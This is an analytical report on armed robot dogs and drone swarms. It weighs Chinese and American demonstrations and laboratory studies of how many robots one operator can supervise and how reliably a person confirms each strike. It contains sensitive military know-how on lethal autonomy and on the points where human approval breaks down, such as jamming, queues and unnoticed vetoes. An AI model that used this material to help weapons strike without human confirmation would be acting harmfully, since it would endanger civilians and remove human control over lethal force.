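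CCTV broadcast what it called the first full demonstration on 25 March 2026. The developers had placed a command vehicle and two similar-looking vehicles on a test range. According to *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), a script from the broadcaster's video service, CCTV+, Atlas scouted the area, identified the command vehicle by itself, and launched drones, one of which is shown on film striking it. Zhang Wei, a CETC engineer who narrated the demonstration, announced that the swarm had identified the vehicle and then said, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike."

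CCTV+ describes the whole sequence, from reconnaissance to impact, without mentioning human confirmation, but the script doesn't establish whether anyone approved the strike. It lists a shot of an operator at work, and there was evidently a pause between identification and attack in which someone could have pressed a button. Zhang's "we" might even mean that a person gave the order. The confirmation requirement in the March press coverage is about the wolves and may not cover the drones.

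The demonstration is also weak evidence that Atlas can tell vehicles apart. A system that picked one of the three vehicles at random would be right one time in three, and would have about a 70% chance of at least one hit in three attempts. Atlas may well do much better than that, but one success that the broadcaster chose to air isn't enough to show it. The developers also knew what the three vehicles looked like and could have trained the software on them.

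A harder test would include a range with no command vehicle. The right response would be to attack nothing, so software that always picks the best match among the available objects would fail.

It is also unclear who chose the target. If an operator ordered an attack on "the command vehicle", and the range had only one, she arguably selected an individual target and left the software to find it. But if the software picked the wrong vehicle, the drone would hit something that no person had chosen. If someone checked the picture before the strike, they would catch some of those mistakes.

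The test had one target, so it shows little about how an operator would cope with dozens. If each of the 48 drones from one launcher found a target of its own, the nominations might arrive three seconds apart, like the launches. An operator who spent ten seconds on each picture would have checked 14 of them by the time the last one arrived. Two launchers working at once would produce 96 nominations in the same period, of which the operator could still check only 14.

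### Three claims about one operator

Two months before the Atlas broadcast, CCTV reported on a different swarm, claiming that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) repeats the claim, and Asia Society (2026) dates the report to 20 January and attributes the test to the military's National University of Defense Technology. According to DroneXL, the algorithm was trained in simulators and live flights, and the soldier commands "desired effects" instead of piloting individual aircraft. A desired effect could be the destruction of one particular radar or of every vehicle on a road, so it is unclear from the phrase whether the soldier approves each strike.

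| | Robot wolves | Atlas | University swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | China North Industries Group | CETC | National University of Defense Technology |
| What one person reportedly commands | A pack, of unstated size | Up to 96 drones | More than 200 drones |
| Confirmation before a strike | Reported | Not mentioned in the broadcaster's script | Unclear from "desired effects" |

Each of these three claims concerns a different system from a different organisation, but readers of the technology press could easily combine them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* reports that one soldier can control a group of wolves, and that the wolves can coordinate with drones. It gives Atlas as an example of such drones, then mentions the 200-drone swarm and its single operator. Someone reading quickly might conclude that one soldier can control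 a wolf pack and 96 or 200 drones at the same time.

The published accounts of these demonstrations do not describe one person controlling both the wolves and the drones. CGTN reports that the wolves can coordinate with drones, and Wu Peixin, a defence commentator, told China Daily that the two could form a joint network for reconnaissance and strikes. This needs only a shared map or a video feed, and the wolves and drones can have separate operators, as in the July 2025 exercise. One person may have run both in a private test, but even the developers do not seem to claim this, and anyone who does would need to provide evidence.

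In December 2026, a Chinese humanoid robot appeared in a video with three robot wolves. Geekweek's *Chiński robo-żołnierz wygląda jak z filmu. I dowodzi watahą robo-wilków* (2026), from a Polish technology site, reported that the humanoid commands the pack. 24 Канал's *Ползает и повторяет движения человека* (2026), from a Ukrainian outlet relaying China's Global Times, described a machine that crawls, carries an explosive charge and repeats the movements of its human operator. A robot that copies a person's movements may be useful for handling explosives, but it seems unlikely to command the pack itself.

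### The gaps that CETC admits

On 6 September 2026, CETC's research institute published an assessment of Chinese drone swarms, which Liang (2026) summarised for the Global Times in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The institute warned that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective" and that people are too easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together.

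It judged swarms on five capabilities and reported progress and shortcomings in each:

- Swarms of identical drones can recover from losses, broken communications and jamming, but mixed groups of different machines remain a challenge when an opponent denies them communications.
- Several drones can combine their sensor data to find targets and see through camouflage, but they still need to get better at spotting small targets in cluttered surroundings.
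- Large swarms can change formation, plan paths and divide tasks, while developers are still exploring how to make them adapt their tactics to an opponent.
- Swarms can carry out a whole attack, from reconnaissance to damage assessment, but gaps remain in coordination between air, ground and sea machines.
- Swarms can learn from experience, though not yet fully by themselves during operations.

The fourth item counts against the merged story. CETC, the maker of Atlas, considers air-ground coordination unfinished six months after its big demonstration. It expects mixed swarms to become viable only gradually, after breakthroughs in algorithms and networking, so one person commanding wolves and drones as a single force is presumably some way off.

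The second item matters when the operator confirms a target. CETC was writing about drones, but a person in a doorway on a busy street is also a small target in cluttered surroundings. If software still struggles to recognize such targets, the operator's check of the picture is most needed in the urban settings where the army is rehearsing with its wolves.

These admissions of shortcomings are more believable than boasts would be, because they work against CETC's interest in selling Atlas. But CETC also has something to gain from them. It complained of redundant projects and hype elsewhere in the industry, and called for more research on mixed swarms and resistance to jamming, which it would be well placed to do.

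### Coordination without communication

Zhang Wei described a more ambitious goal to CCTV in March. According to eWeek, citing the South China Morning Post, he wanted "coordination without communication", in which drones understand one another's intentions without exchanging signals. Each drone would have to infer what the others were about to do, perhaps by watching their movements or by following the same rules. In the previous section's auction example, the three scouts would have to divide up the bridge, the crossroads and the hill without hearing any bids.

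The goal does not by itself remove the human. A drone that exchanges no signals with its neighbours could still communicate with its operator and wait for permission. Eliminating signals between drones might even help the operator, since it would leave more radio capacity for pictures.

Developers want drones that need no communication so that they can work under jamming, but jamming heavy enough to stop the drones from communicating will often cut off the operator as well. A drone that keeps complete radio silence also cannot get the operator's confirmation, because it has to send a picture before the operator can answer.

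The operator could still approve a particular target before launch. In the Atlas demonstration, reconnaissance found the command vehicle before the attack drones took off, so a person had time to check the image and approve the target. The drones could then have flown to it in radio silence, much like a homing missile. This works reasonably well for a parked vehicle, as long as it doesn't move and no one approaches it.

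It does not work for targets that the drones discover when they arrive. Without a link, the drones must either hold fire or strike without confirmation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes a "zero signal" claim from CETC's engineers, but the claim does not specify which the drones would do. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers are aiming for "large-scale full autonomy". If that includes strikes on newly found targets, those strikes would happen without confirmation.

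Silent coordination would also make it more likely that one drone carries out a strike the operator approved for another, because each drone would be predicting which one was going to attack, and two drones' predictions might differ.

### Human intent, machine execution

Singleton and colleagues sum up the Chinese military's thinking with a phrase they translate as "human-set intent, machine-executed operations". Commanders set the objectives, constraints and limits on escalation. Machines then carry out the tasks, coordinate with one another and reassign units as the fighting develops.

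This doctrine is looser than what China Daily reports about the wolves. A commander who sets an aim and some limits approves a policy rather than a particular target. The two are compatible, since the limits could include confirmation. But an army could also follow the doctrine without having anyone look at a picture before a robot fires.

This may not be Chinese doctrine. The memo's source for the phrase is "Foreign Militaries Accelerating Intelligent Empowerment of Combat Force Systems" (title translated), a July 2025 article in a Chinese military publication. An article about foreign armies may reflect what Chinese officers admire, or it may only describe other countries' plans. Singleton and colleagues present the phrase as the approach of current Chinese military writing, but it is probably better read as a plausible summary than as an official rule.

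Other evidence suggests that the idea has support. *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, summarises an article in The Diplomat about research on lethal autonomous drone swarms for urban warfare. The research has links to the Chinese military, and The Diplomat described an effort to delegate battlefield decisions to AI, with minimal human oversight of strikes. Armies fund plenty of research that they never deploy, but this effort fits poorly with the assurance that the wolves always wait for a human.

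In their FDD memo, Singleton and colleagues found that open Chinese military writing covers what unmanned systems can do extensively, but appears less developed on how to keep human oversight reliable when machines work fast, with poor communications and little supervision. They regard this gap as a source of risk in a crisis, especially over Taiwan.

In its memo, the FDD urges Washington to constrain China's robotics programmes, find and exploit weaknesses in its military robots, and build up American industry to compete. The FDD insists that the wolves "are not propaganda props", but its case for these policies would be weaker if they were. Much of the memo's description of the wolves also comes from CCTV footage and Chinese commentary, so it cannot independently confirm that they perform as advertised.

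The observation about oversight holds up fairly well against these objections. A reader can check it by looking for Chinese publications that explain, say, how a pack behaves when its operator stops responding, and one good example would weaken it. But it covers only open writing, and the Chinese military may have detailed rules on oversight that it keeps secret, as armies often do.

### What staged footage can establish

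The films establish that the wolves exist in several versions, can walk over rough ground and climb stairs, and can carry and fire weapons. Chinese soldiers train with them. The films also establish that Swarm-2 can launch drones and that at least one drone hit a vehicle on a range. The filmmakers had an interest in impressing viewers, but that is not enough reason to dismiss all this as computer graphics.

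Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the wolf footage is meant partly to instil pride at home and partly to intimidate adversaries. It also advertises a product. The volume of coverage adds little evidence, because many of the articles repeat the same CCTV broadcasts, sometimes third- or fourth-hand. DroneXL's account of the 200 drones came from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which took it from the South China Morning Post, which took it from CCTV. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* repeats CCTV's comparison of Atlas to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, but it is unusual in saying plainly that nobody has independently verified any of the claims.

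The number of drones is one thing a viewer can't check. The Atlas clip from CCTV+ lasts 79 seconds and includes an animation of the swarm. Launching all 48 drones from one launcher at three-second intervals takes 141 seconds, so the clip is too short to show that at normal speed, let alone one person managing 96 drones. A shot of one operator at a screen also doesn't rule out others in the same vehicle.

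It is even harder to judge autonomy from film, because a robot that finds its own way around a corner looks the same as one steered by a person. Janes, a defence publisher, covered an earlier exercise with a small robot dog that, according to CCTV, could plan its own routes and avoid obstacles. The Global Times reported that soldiers controlled the robot remotely during the exercise as it scouted the streets.

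The Chinese reports on the robot wolves and Atlas describe no trial of whether the machines can fire without an operator's permission. Such a trial would withhold permission and check whether a wolf still fires, then repeat the test with the radio jammed, with the target moving, and with several wolves requesting permission at once. Film of a soldier pressing a button before a wolf fires would not be enough, because the wolf might also be able to fire without the button.

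## Field trials of armed robot dogs and supervised swarms

American trials are better documented in public than the Chinese demonstrations because some of the engineers have published what went wrong. But the best-documented trials used unarmed swarms. The armed robot dogs have appeared singly or in pairs, in tests the military has said little about.

### Robot dogs with rifles

In May 2024, Onyx Industries told reporters at a trade show that US Marine special operators were using robot dogs fitted with SENTRY, its remote weapon mount. SENTRY has ordinary and infrared cameras and software that looks for targets. Altman and Parken (2024), in *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*, reported that two dogs built by Ghost Robotics carried rifles of different calibres on the mounts. Eric Shell, Onyx's head of business development, said the dogs were working in tunnels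 and guarding perimeters.

According to Shell, SENTRY scans an area by itself and locks on to drones, people and vehicles. It then alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. If this is accurate, the software nominates targets and a person is in the loop for firing. Shell was describing the gun, so it is unclear from his account who steers the dog.

The Marine command issued a more cautious statement the next day, saying that it was evaluating the robots, not fielding them, that weapons were only one of many possible payloads, and that it followed Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. It added that Onyx's comments might better describe the company's current or future products. The only detailed description of how a person approves each shot therefore comes from a salesman, and the Marines declined to confirm that it applies to any system they have.

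Shell also said that an operator could run SENTRY over any communications network, from anywhere in the world. That keeps the operator safe, but someone on another continent knows only what the cameras show. Radio works poorly in tunnels, so they would be a convenient place to test whether the dog holds its fire when it loses its signal. Neither Shell nor the Marine statement mentioned such a test.

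The US Army tested the same model of dog with a rifle for shooting down drones, in an exercise at Fort Drum, New York. TWZ's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* reports that the Army's video appears to show people controlling the gun with tablets, which would make it a remotely operated weapon that a person both aims and fires. TWZ could not establish whether the gun also takes cues from other sensors, but thought some automated targeting would be highly preferable for this job.

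TWZ is probably right, since a small drone is hard to hit when the operator aims by dragging a finger across a tablet. Human confirmation is also less important when the target is a machine. But as TWZ notes, a robot dog with a rifle can shoot at other things. An army that let the dog fire at drones by itself would need a reliable way to keep it from firing at anything else without confirmation.

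### A swarm in a mock town

Evidence about one person supervising many robots comes mainly from DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. It aimed to let small infantry units use more than 250 air and ground robots in cities, according to The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built separate systems and tested them in field exercises from 2018 to 2021, mostly at military training towns.

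The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. Its mock town is about 300 metres across and has some 45 buildings, including a church, a mosque and an embassy. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion there. The swarm had to scout the town, isolate its main targets and then raid them. The robots were small commercial drones and wheeled rovers that carried Bluetooth transmitters in place of weapons. When a robot and a simulated enemy came within range, either could knock out the other.

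*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how the Raytheon team's "swarm commander" supervised a swarm of different kinds of robots. The commander stood in a second-floor room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander could start each phase with a single command. After that, the commander sent out "tactics", ready-made tasks such as surveying a building. The commander could pick the robots for a tactic or let software choose nearby ones with the right equipment.

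In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams explained that software also let a drone with a low battery call for a replacement and fly home without involving the commander. She thinks such behaviour lets one person supervise so many machines.

The Northrop team's operator drew areas and routes on a map using a laptop and mouse. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes one opening plan that sent out every available robot with nine tactics and fourteen drawn marks. Fixed-wing drones went first, quadcopters a minute later, and ground robots a minute after that. By the end of the exercise, one operator had 174 real robots in use at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

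This is good evidence that directing the movement of a large swarm can take little more work than directing a small one, but it is weaker evidence about fighting. The Northrop ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to drive through doorways, so the team mostly took part in the scouting phase. Attempts to engage simulated enemies and enter buildings often failed for the same reason.

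### The other people behind one operator

Over several exercises, the Northrop team divided its work into five roles:

| Role | Work | People at Fort Campbell |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets objectives and changes the plan, but does not command the robots directly | 1 |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into orders for the swarm and reports what it finds | 1 |
| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and the robots, and fixes faults remotely | 1 |
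| Field operations officer | Manages launch, recovery, maintenance and safety | 1 |
| Field support | Helps to deploy, recover and maintain the robots | 8 or 9 |

An engineer from the radio supplier also helped, bringing the total to 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about 12 or 13 robots per person. "One operator" refers only to the person in the second row.

Taranta and colleagues acknowledge this. They reasonably attribute much of the field work to short battery life and the safety rules of a large experiment, and they expect to need fewer support staff as the technology improves. But a real mission would also need the commander, the operator and the health engineer. Even with only those three, the ratio would be 58 robots per person rather than 174.

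The team also chose the roles to match how much one person could handle. The operator's workload was manageable partly because other people did the rest of the work. For example, when a single robot needed attention, the operator could ask the health engineer to command it.

Raytheon's "swarm commander" did roughly the same job as Northrop's operator. Another team member chose the plans and tactics and passed instructions to the commander. Others changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that relayed orders. The team had to change many batteries because the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes at a time and some shifts lasted three and a half hours.

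None of Northrop's five roles is dedicated to checking targets, so an army that wanted a person to confirm each strike would have to add that work to the operator's job or assign it to someone else. The Raytheon team's measurements suggest that a person other than the operator should usually do it.

### Half an hour of overload

At Fort Campbell, Adams and her colleagues measured how hard the swarm commander was working. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded speech. Every five seconds, software combined these and other estimates into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. An experimenter also asked the commander about workload, stress and tiredness roughly every ten minutes.

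The researchers collected data on twelve shifts, with two people taking turns as commander. Rain forced four of the shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated. On the main days in the mock town, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range. Each score covers five seconds, so that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title.

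The overload came in bursts, though. On 16 November, DARPA brought in visitors, and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible for the first half hour. The robots got in one another's way over the launch area, and the commander stepped in to clear the jams sooner than usual. About 16% of the scores were in the overload range while the visitors watched, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest burst that day lasted three and a half minutes and came after most of the visitors had left, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active, which the enemy had knocked out and which needed new batteries.

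The next day, gusts reached 28 miles an hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in, and the mobile network linking the robots kept failing. The longest overload of the study lasted a little over four minutes. It came when hardly any robots were moving, while the commander was struggling to get orders through a system the team had just restarted.

At 13:31 the commander launched the mission plan with real drones. The headset was receiving no data from them, and almost at once some began to fall. Colleagues were asking for a recall, but the commander could not give orders until the data came back. The first attempts to recall the model that was falling came at 13:37, six minutes after the launch.

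Wind and a bad network caused the failure without any enemy action. If those drones had been armed and the commander had held only a veto, nobody could have used that veto for several minutes.

In Northrop's system, all of the operator's tactics passed through one piece of software, and Taranta and colleagues warn that nobody could command the swarm if that software failed. They planned to run copies of it on the robots.

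In both bursts on these days, the commander was dealing with robots that had not done what they were supposed to, or whose condition was unclear. One of the two commanders later reported feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software to assign robots and having to pick them by hand for every tactic. The work then grows with the number of robots again, which removes the main advantage of commanding a swarm. A separate person checking targets would at least be free of that work during a burst.

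### Whose workload, and how many robots?

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 3%, chiefly that the researchers could not measure visual workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so they used an average from a model of a different task. They expected vision to be a primary part of the commander's work, and one commander ranked it first. Confirming a strike would also be mostly visual work, such as judging whether a figure in a picture is holding a rifle, and this is the kind of effort on which the study was weakest.

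The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. The software seems to have overestimated physical effort because stress can also raise a person's heart rate. These errors do not all bias the estimate in the same direction, so the true share of overload could be higher or lower.

The commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the software did. Either the software overestimated it or the commanders did not notice how busy they were. The second possibility would be worrying in an armed swarm, because an operator who feels fine has no reason to slow down or ask for help.

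Both commanders had also helped to develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and used the headset for several hours a week. Their performance can show that the job is possible, but not that an ordinary soldier could do it after a short course.

On the two single-commander shifts that the study describes minute by minute, the count passed 100 only with simulated vehicles included. Real and simulated robots look much the same to the commander, so this is a fair test of giving orders, but it makes handling problems easier because the simulated robots never got stuck and always carried out their tactics. The Northrop team's 174 robots were all real, but Taranta and colleagues left a full user study for later.

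In its largest deployment, on 18 November, the Raytheon team placed 140 real robots in the launch area and used two commanders, one for the west of their part of the town and one for the east. The researchers measured only one commander's workload, which stayed in the normal range throughout. This was a single shift with many technical problems, but it suggests that adding a second operator with a separate area may be a simple way to prevent overload. An army that has already brought a dozen people to launch a swarm can probably spare one more to help command it.

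### Armed vehicles in 2026

Two later trials added real or simulated weapons and used fewer machines, two in one and four in the other. Both used vehicles from Overland AI, a Seattle company that grew out of RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). RACER, another DARPA programme, began in 2021. Its purpose was to produce off-road driving software for any vehicle with suitable sensors (Daigle, 2026, *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*).

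From 20 April to 8 May 2026, American soldiers used two of Overland AI's vehicles in an exercise in the Moroccan desert. One vehicle provided covering fire from a remote weapon station while the other launched an explosive charge to clear a wire obstacle. In its press release, Overland AI (2026) says soldiers were planning missions and assigning tasks to several vehicles within hours of starting to learn the system. The exercise is more relevant to ordinary units than a test with two developers, but two vehicles are far fewer than a swarm, and the claim about quick learning comes from the company selling the system.

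The release does not mention who approved the shots. The weapon station is a standard Army model, the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, whose name implies that a person controls it. But the company calls the whole demonstration "autonomous combat operations" without distinguishing the driving from the shooting.

DARPA was clearer about the second trial, at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that an operator received a tip about a simulated threat, with some satellite imagery, and sent four vehicles to investigate. One scouted ahead while the others waited. A Spanish news report based on the US Army's account, OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, adds that the scout detected a possible target halfway up a hill, stopped, and waited for orders. Two vehicles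 moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle came forward to inspect the result.

Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that the movement, detection and tracking were autonomous, but that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". Chinese media describe the same division for the robot wolves, and in both cases the assurance comes from the side running the demonstration. The Fort Knox account, however, gives more detail about what the person sees.

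Each detection reached the operator as a cropped image. Cropping makes it quicker to see what the software has found, but it can also cut bystanders out of the picture. Gregory said the operator had full control over how to respond to what the robots saw, but it is unclear from this whether the operator could look at anything the robots had left out.

The reports also leave the number of supervisors unclear. OKDIARIO mentions an operator who assigned the mission and operators who followed the vehicles from a room. Four vehicles and one simulated rocket would not have strained one person much anyway. DARPA planned another test for December, this time with serving soldiers.

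### Printed codes instead of people

In the OFFSET exercises at Fort Campbell, drones fell in the wind, robots jammed the launch area, and people had to keep hand controllers warm inside their clothes. Programmers are unlikely to put every such mishap into a laboratory simulation, so field trials are the best available way to find out how these failures add to an operator's work.

The trials are much less informative about the decision to shoot. At Fort Campbell, the organisers put up 1,901 square printed codes to represent almost everything the swarm might find, including fighters, civilians, bombs and medics. According to Taranta and colleagues, a robot could read the outer part of a code from further away, but that part showed only a general class such as "person". The robot had to get closer to read the inner part, which showed whether that person was hostile, friendly or harmless.

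The robots looked up each code in a table, so no one had to tell a rifle from a broom, which is the hardest part of the problem. A robot could also respond automatically when it recognised a code. The commander's duties, as Adams and colleagues describe them, were mainly to give orders and keep track of the swarm, and did not include approving each simulated strike. The overload figure therefore leaves out the work of approving strikes.

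The Northrop trials suggest how much work that could be. In one run, 100 robots made about 600 detections in the first 20 minutes. Most may not have been enemies, since many codes marked buildings or harmless objects. But if one in ten had been a possible fighter, and the operator had spent ten seconds checking each, the 60 checks would have taken ten minutes, half of the operator's time. If one in five had been, the checks would have taken the full 20 minutes, leaving the operator no time to command the swarm.

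The enemy was also easier than a real one. The printed codes that represented it disabled many robots, but they couldn't hide at the sound of a drone. The network failures were not caused by an opponent, who would try to cause them just as the attack began. Armies already hold exercises in which soldiers play the enemy and jam the radio, and a field trial could improve on this one by doing the same.

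Civilians are harder to stage. Actors can carry brooms, run away or stand next to a fighter, and researchers could count how many of them the operator approves for a simulated strike. That would be far more useful than another record for the number of robots in the air. But a trial can't reproduce the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone, which might make operators slower to approve strikes, or the fear that waiting will get a friend killed, which might make them faster. The error rate it measures could therefore be too high or too low.

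## Experiments on how many robots one person can supervise

A field trial shows whether one team could run one swarm. Since the early 2000s, laboratory researchers have wanted a more general method that uses the performance of robots and their controls to calculate *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

### Deriving fan-out from two times

Suppose a scout robot can search for three minutes before it gets stuck or runs out of instructions. The operator then needs 20 seconds to work out what is wrong and give a new order. The three minutes are the robot's *neglect time* (NT), how long it works acceptably well unattended. The 20 seconds are its *interaction time* (IT), how long it needs the operator's attention.

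When the operator finishes with one scout, she has 180 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can attend to nine others, for 20 seconds each. With the original scout, that makes ten:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 180/20 + 1 = 10

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explain the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich get the same answer from the share of the operator's attention that each robot takes. In this example, each scout needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention out of every 200, or a tenth of her time, so she can manage ten.

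An operator with ten of these scouts is always busy, so her *utilisation*, the share of her time taken up by work, is 1. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once utilisation passed 0.7. At that limit she could handle seven scouts.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more time than it saves.

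The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and independent, but the robots in a pack have different roles, and the armed ones rely on the scouts' pictures. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If one robot in the pack needed attention every 60 seconds, an operator who took the robots in turn could fit in only three others, which would cut the team from ten to four. The check still assumes independent tasks, so it doesn't cover an armed robot waiting for a scout's picture.

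### Eighteen robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea by having eight people race for cash prizes. Each had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze. The researchers gave them more robots than they could use and counted how many were moving, on average, at any moment. They tried three kinds of robot in mazes with more and fewer obstacles:

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
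|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around it | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Fan-out ranged from under two to about nine, even though the controls were the same throughout. A smaller screen, which made people scroll, cut fan-out for the best robots in the denser maze from 5.1 to 4.0. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, which means people couldn't keep even one moving all the time.

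Fan-out therefore depends on the robots, the task and the screen as well as the person. A claim that one operator can control 96 drones means little without details of what the drones were doing and how often they needed help.

Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving robots random goals and leaving them alone, but this overestimated how long people would leave them. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave short, easy goals to robots they didn't trust. An operator who distrusts her robots will therefore manage fewer of them, even if they work well.

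### Waiting, and not noticing

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to a robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added two delays. A robot may wait in a queue while she deals with another one, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each scout in the earlier example waits 10 seconds in the queue and 30 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out drops from 10 to 180/60 + 1, or 4.

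In an experiment to measure the delays, 12 people, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people got a text table of the schedule, three got a timeline, and three got a timeline with advice on avoiding busy periods. For the remaining three, software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

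Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when people had not noticed that they needed attention, compared with 35 seconds when they were waiting in the queue. People forgot to fire, left drones circling for no reason, or let them fly into danger. Including all the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of help people had.

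The 36% drop came in the version with the veto, where software handled arming and firing. That should have freed people to watch the drones, but they still missed some that needed new orders. This is a bad sign for human-on-the-loop control, because an operator won't use a veto if she doesn't notice that it's needed.

Help with planning can evidently make supervision worse. The people who got advice became so absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods that they lost track of what was happening at the time, and in the harder session they could not effectively control even four drones.

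Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions could partly reflect differences between individuals. The finding that people lost more time to not noticing than to queues is firmer, since it draws on all 12. But it probably depends on having only four drones, because the queue would matter much more with dozens.

### Moving a group and checking its targets

Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled up to 12 aircraft or up to eight ground vehicles. The commanders at Fort Campbell supervised around 100 robots because they could give one order to many at once. If a single 20-second order keeps a group of 50 robots busy for three minutes, the formula limits the number of groups instead of the number of robots, and the limit would be ten groups, or 500 robots.

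An operator confirming strikes has no such shortcut, because every nomination shows a different person or object. A search-and-rescue simulator in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides the work in the same way. By default, five drones share out 12 possible casualties among themselves without the user's help. The user then looks at the picture from each place and marks it "casualty" or "no casualty".

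The pictures sharpen as the drones get closer, but users can save time by answering early. The simulator scores users by multiplying their answers per minute by their accuracy. Someone who judges six pictures a minute with 95% accuracy scores 5.7, while someone who judges 12 with 60% accuracy scores 7.2. Favoring speed this way may be tolerable in a quick first search for casualties, but for strikes it would reward operators who work faster even if they approve more wrong targets.

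In a hypothetical case, one person must confirm nominations from 96 drones, the number that CETC claims for one operator. If each drone sent one nomination every ten minutes and each review took 20 seconds, the operator would face 32 minutes of review work every ten minutes.

- The swarm sends 96/10 = 9.6 nominations a minute.
- Reviewing them takes 9.6 × 20 = 192 seconds.
- The operator has only 60 seconds in each minute, so her utilisation is 192/60 = 3.2.

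If 9.6 nominations arrive each minute and the operator can review three, the other 6.6 join the queue. After ten minutes, 66 are waiting, which would take her another 22 minutes to review. If strikes went ahead unless she vetoed them within 30 seconds, more than two thirds would proceed without her review.

To keep her utilisation at 0.7, the operator can spend 42 seconds of each minute on reviews, which is enough for 2.1 nominations. Each of the 96 drones could then send one only about every 46 minutes. At the original rate of one every ten minutes, she could serve 21 drones. She could serve all 96 at that rate if she spent 4.4 seconds on each picture, but that is very little time to tell a rifle from a broom.

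Even at a utilisation of 0.7 she would have a queue, because nominations don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of 23 seconds before she starts on a picture, rising to 90 seconds at a utilisation of 0.9. In a real town, nominations would probably bunch up when the drones reached a busy street, so the waits would be longest when the most people were around.

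A 23-second wait and a 20-second review total 43 seconds, almost three times as long as the man in the doorway would need to walk 21 metres.

### When the number of drones changes

Swarms lose drones to faults, flat batteries and enemy fire, and sometimes gain new ones. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied how such changes affect a person watching. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

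In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Whether the swarm had just grown or shrunk hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect workload ratings. Compared with clips where the number had stayed the same, people tended to rate the work as equally hard or harder when the swarm had just shrunk, and equally hard or easier when it had just grown. A little of the strain of watching a larger swarm seems to persist after some of the drones have gone.

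The second study had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number of drones changed by up to 16 at a time. When it changed by eight or more, the effect on workload ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Some participants said that sudden increases made them feel stressed or panicked.

Hunt and colleagues predicted that bigger jumps would shift the workload ratings more. Bigger jumps shifted the ratings less, but the researchers still count the prediction as supported, arguing that a big change "resets" the person's mind. This could be right, but it isn't what they predicted, and they report no significance tests for these comparisons. The effect on accuracy is easier to believe, though it also needs a larger study.

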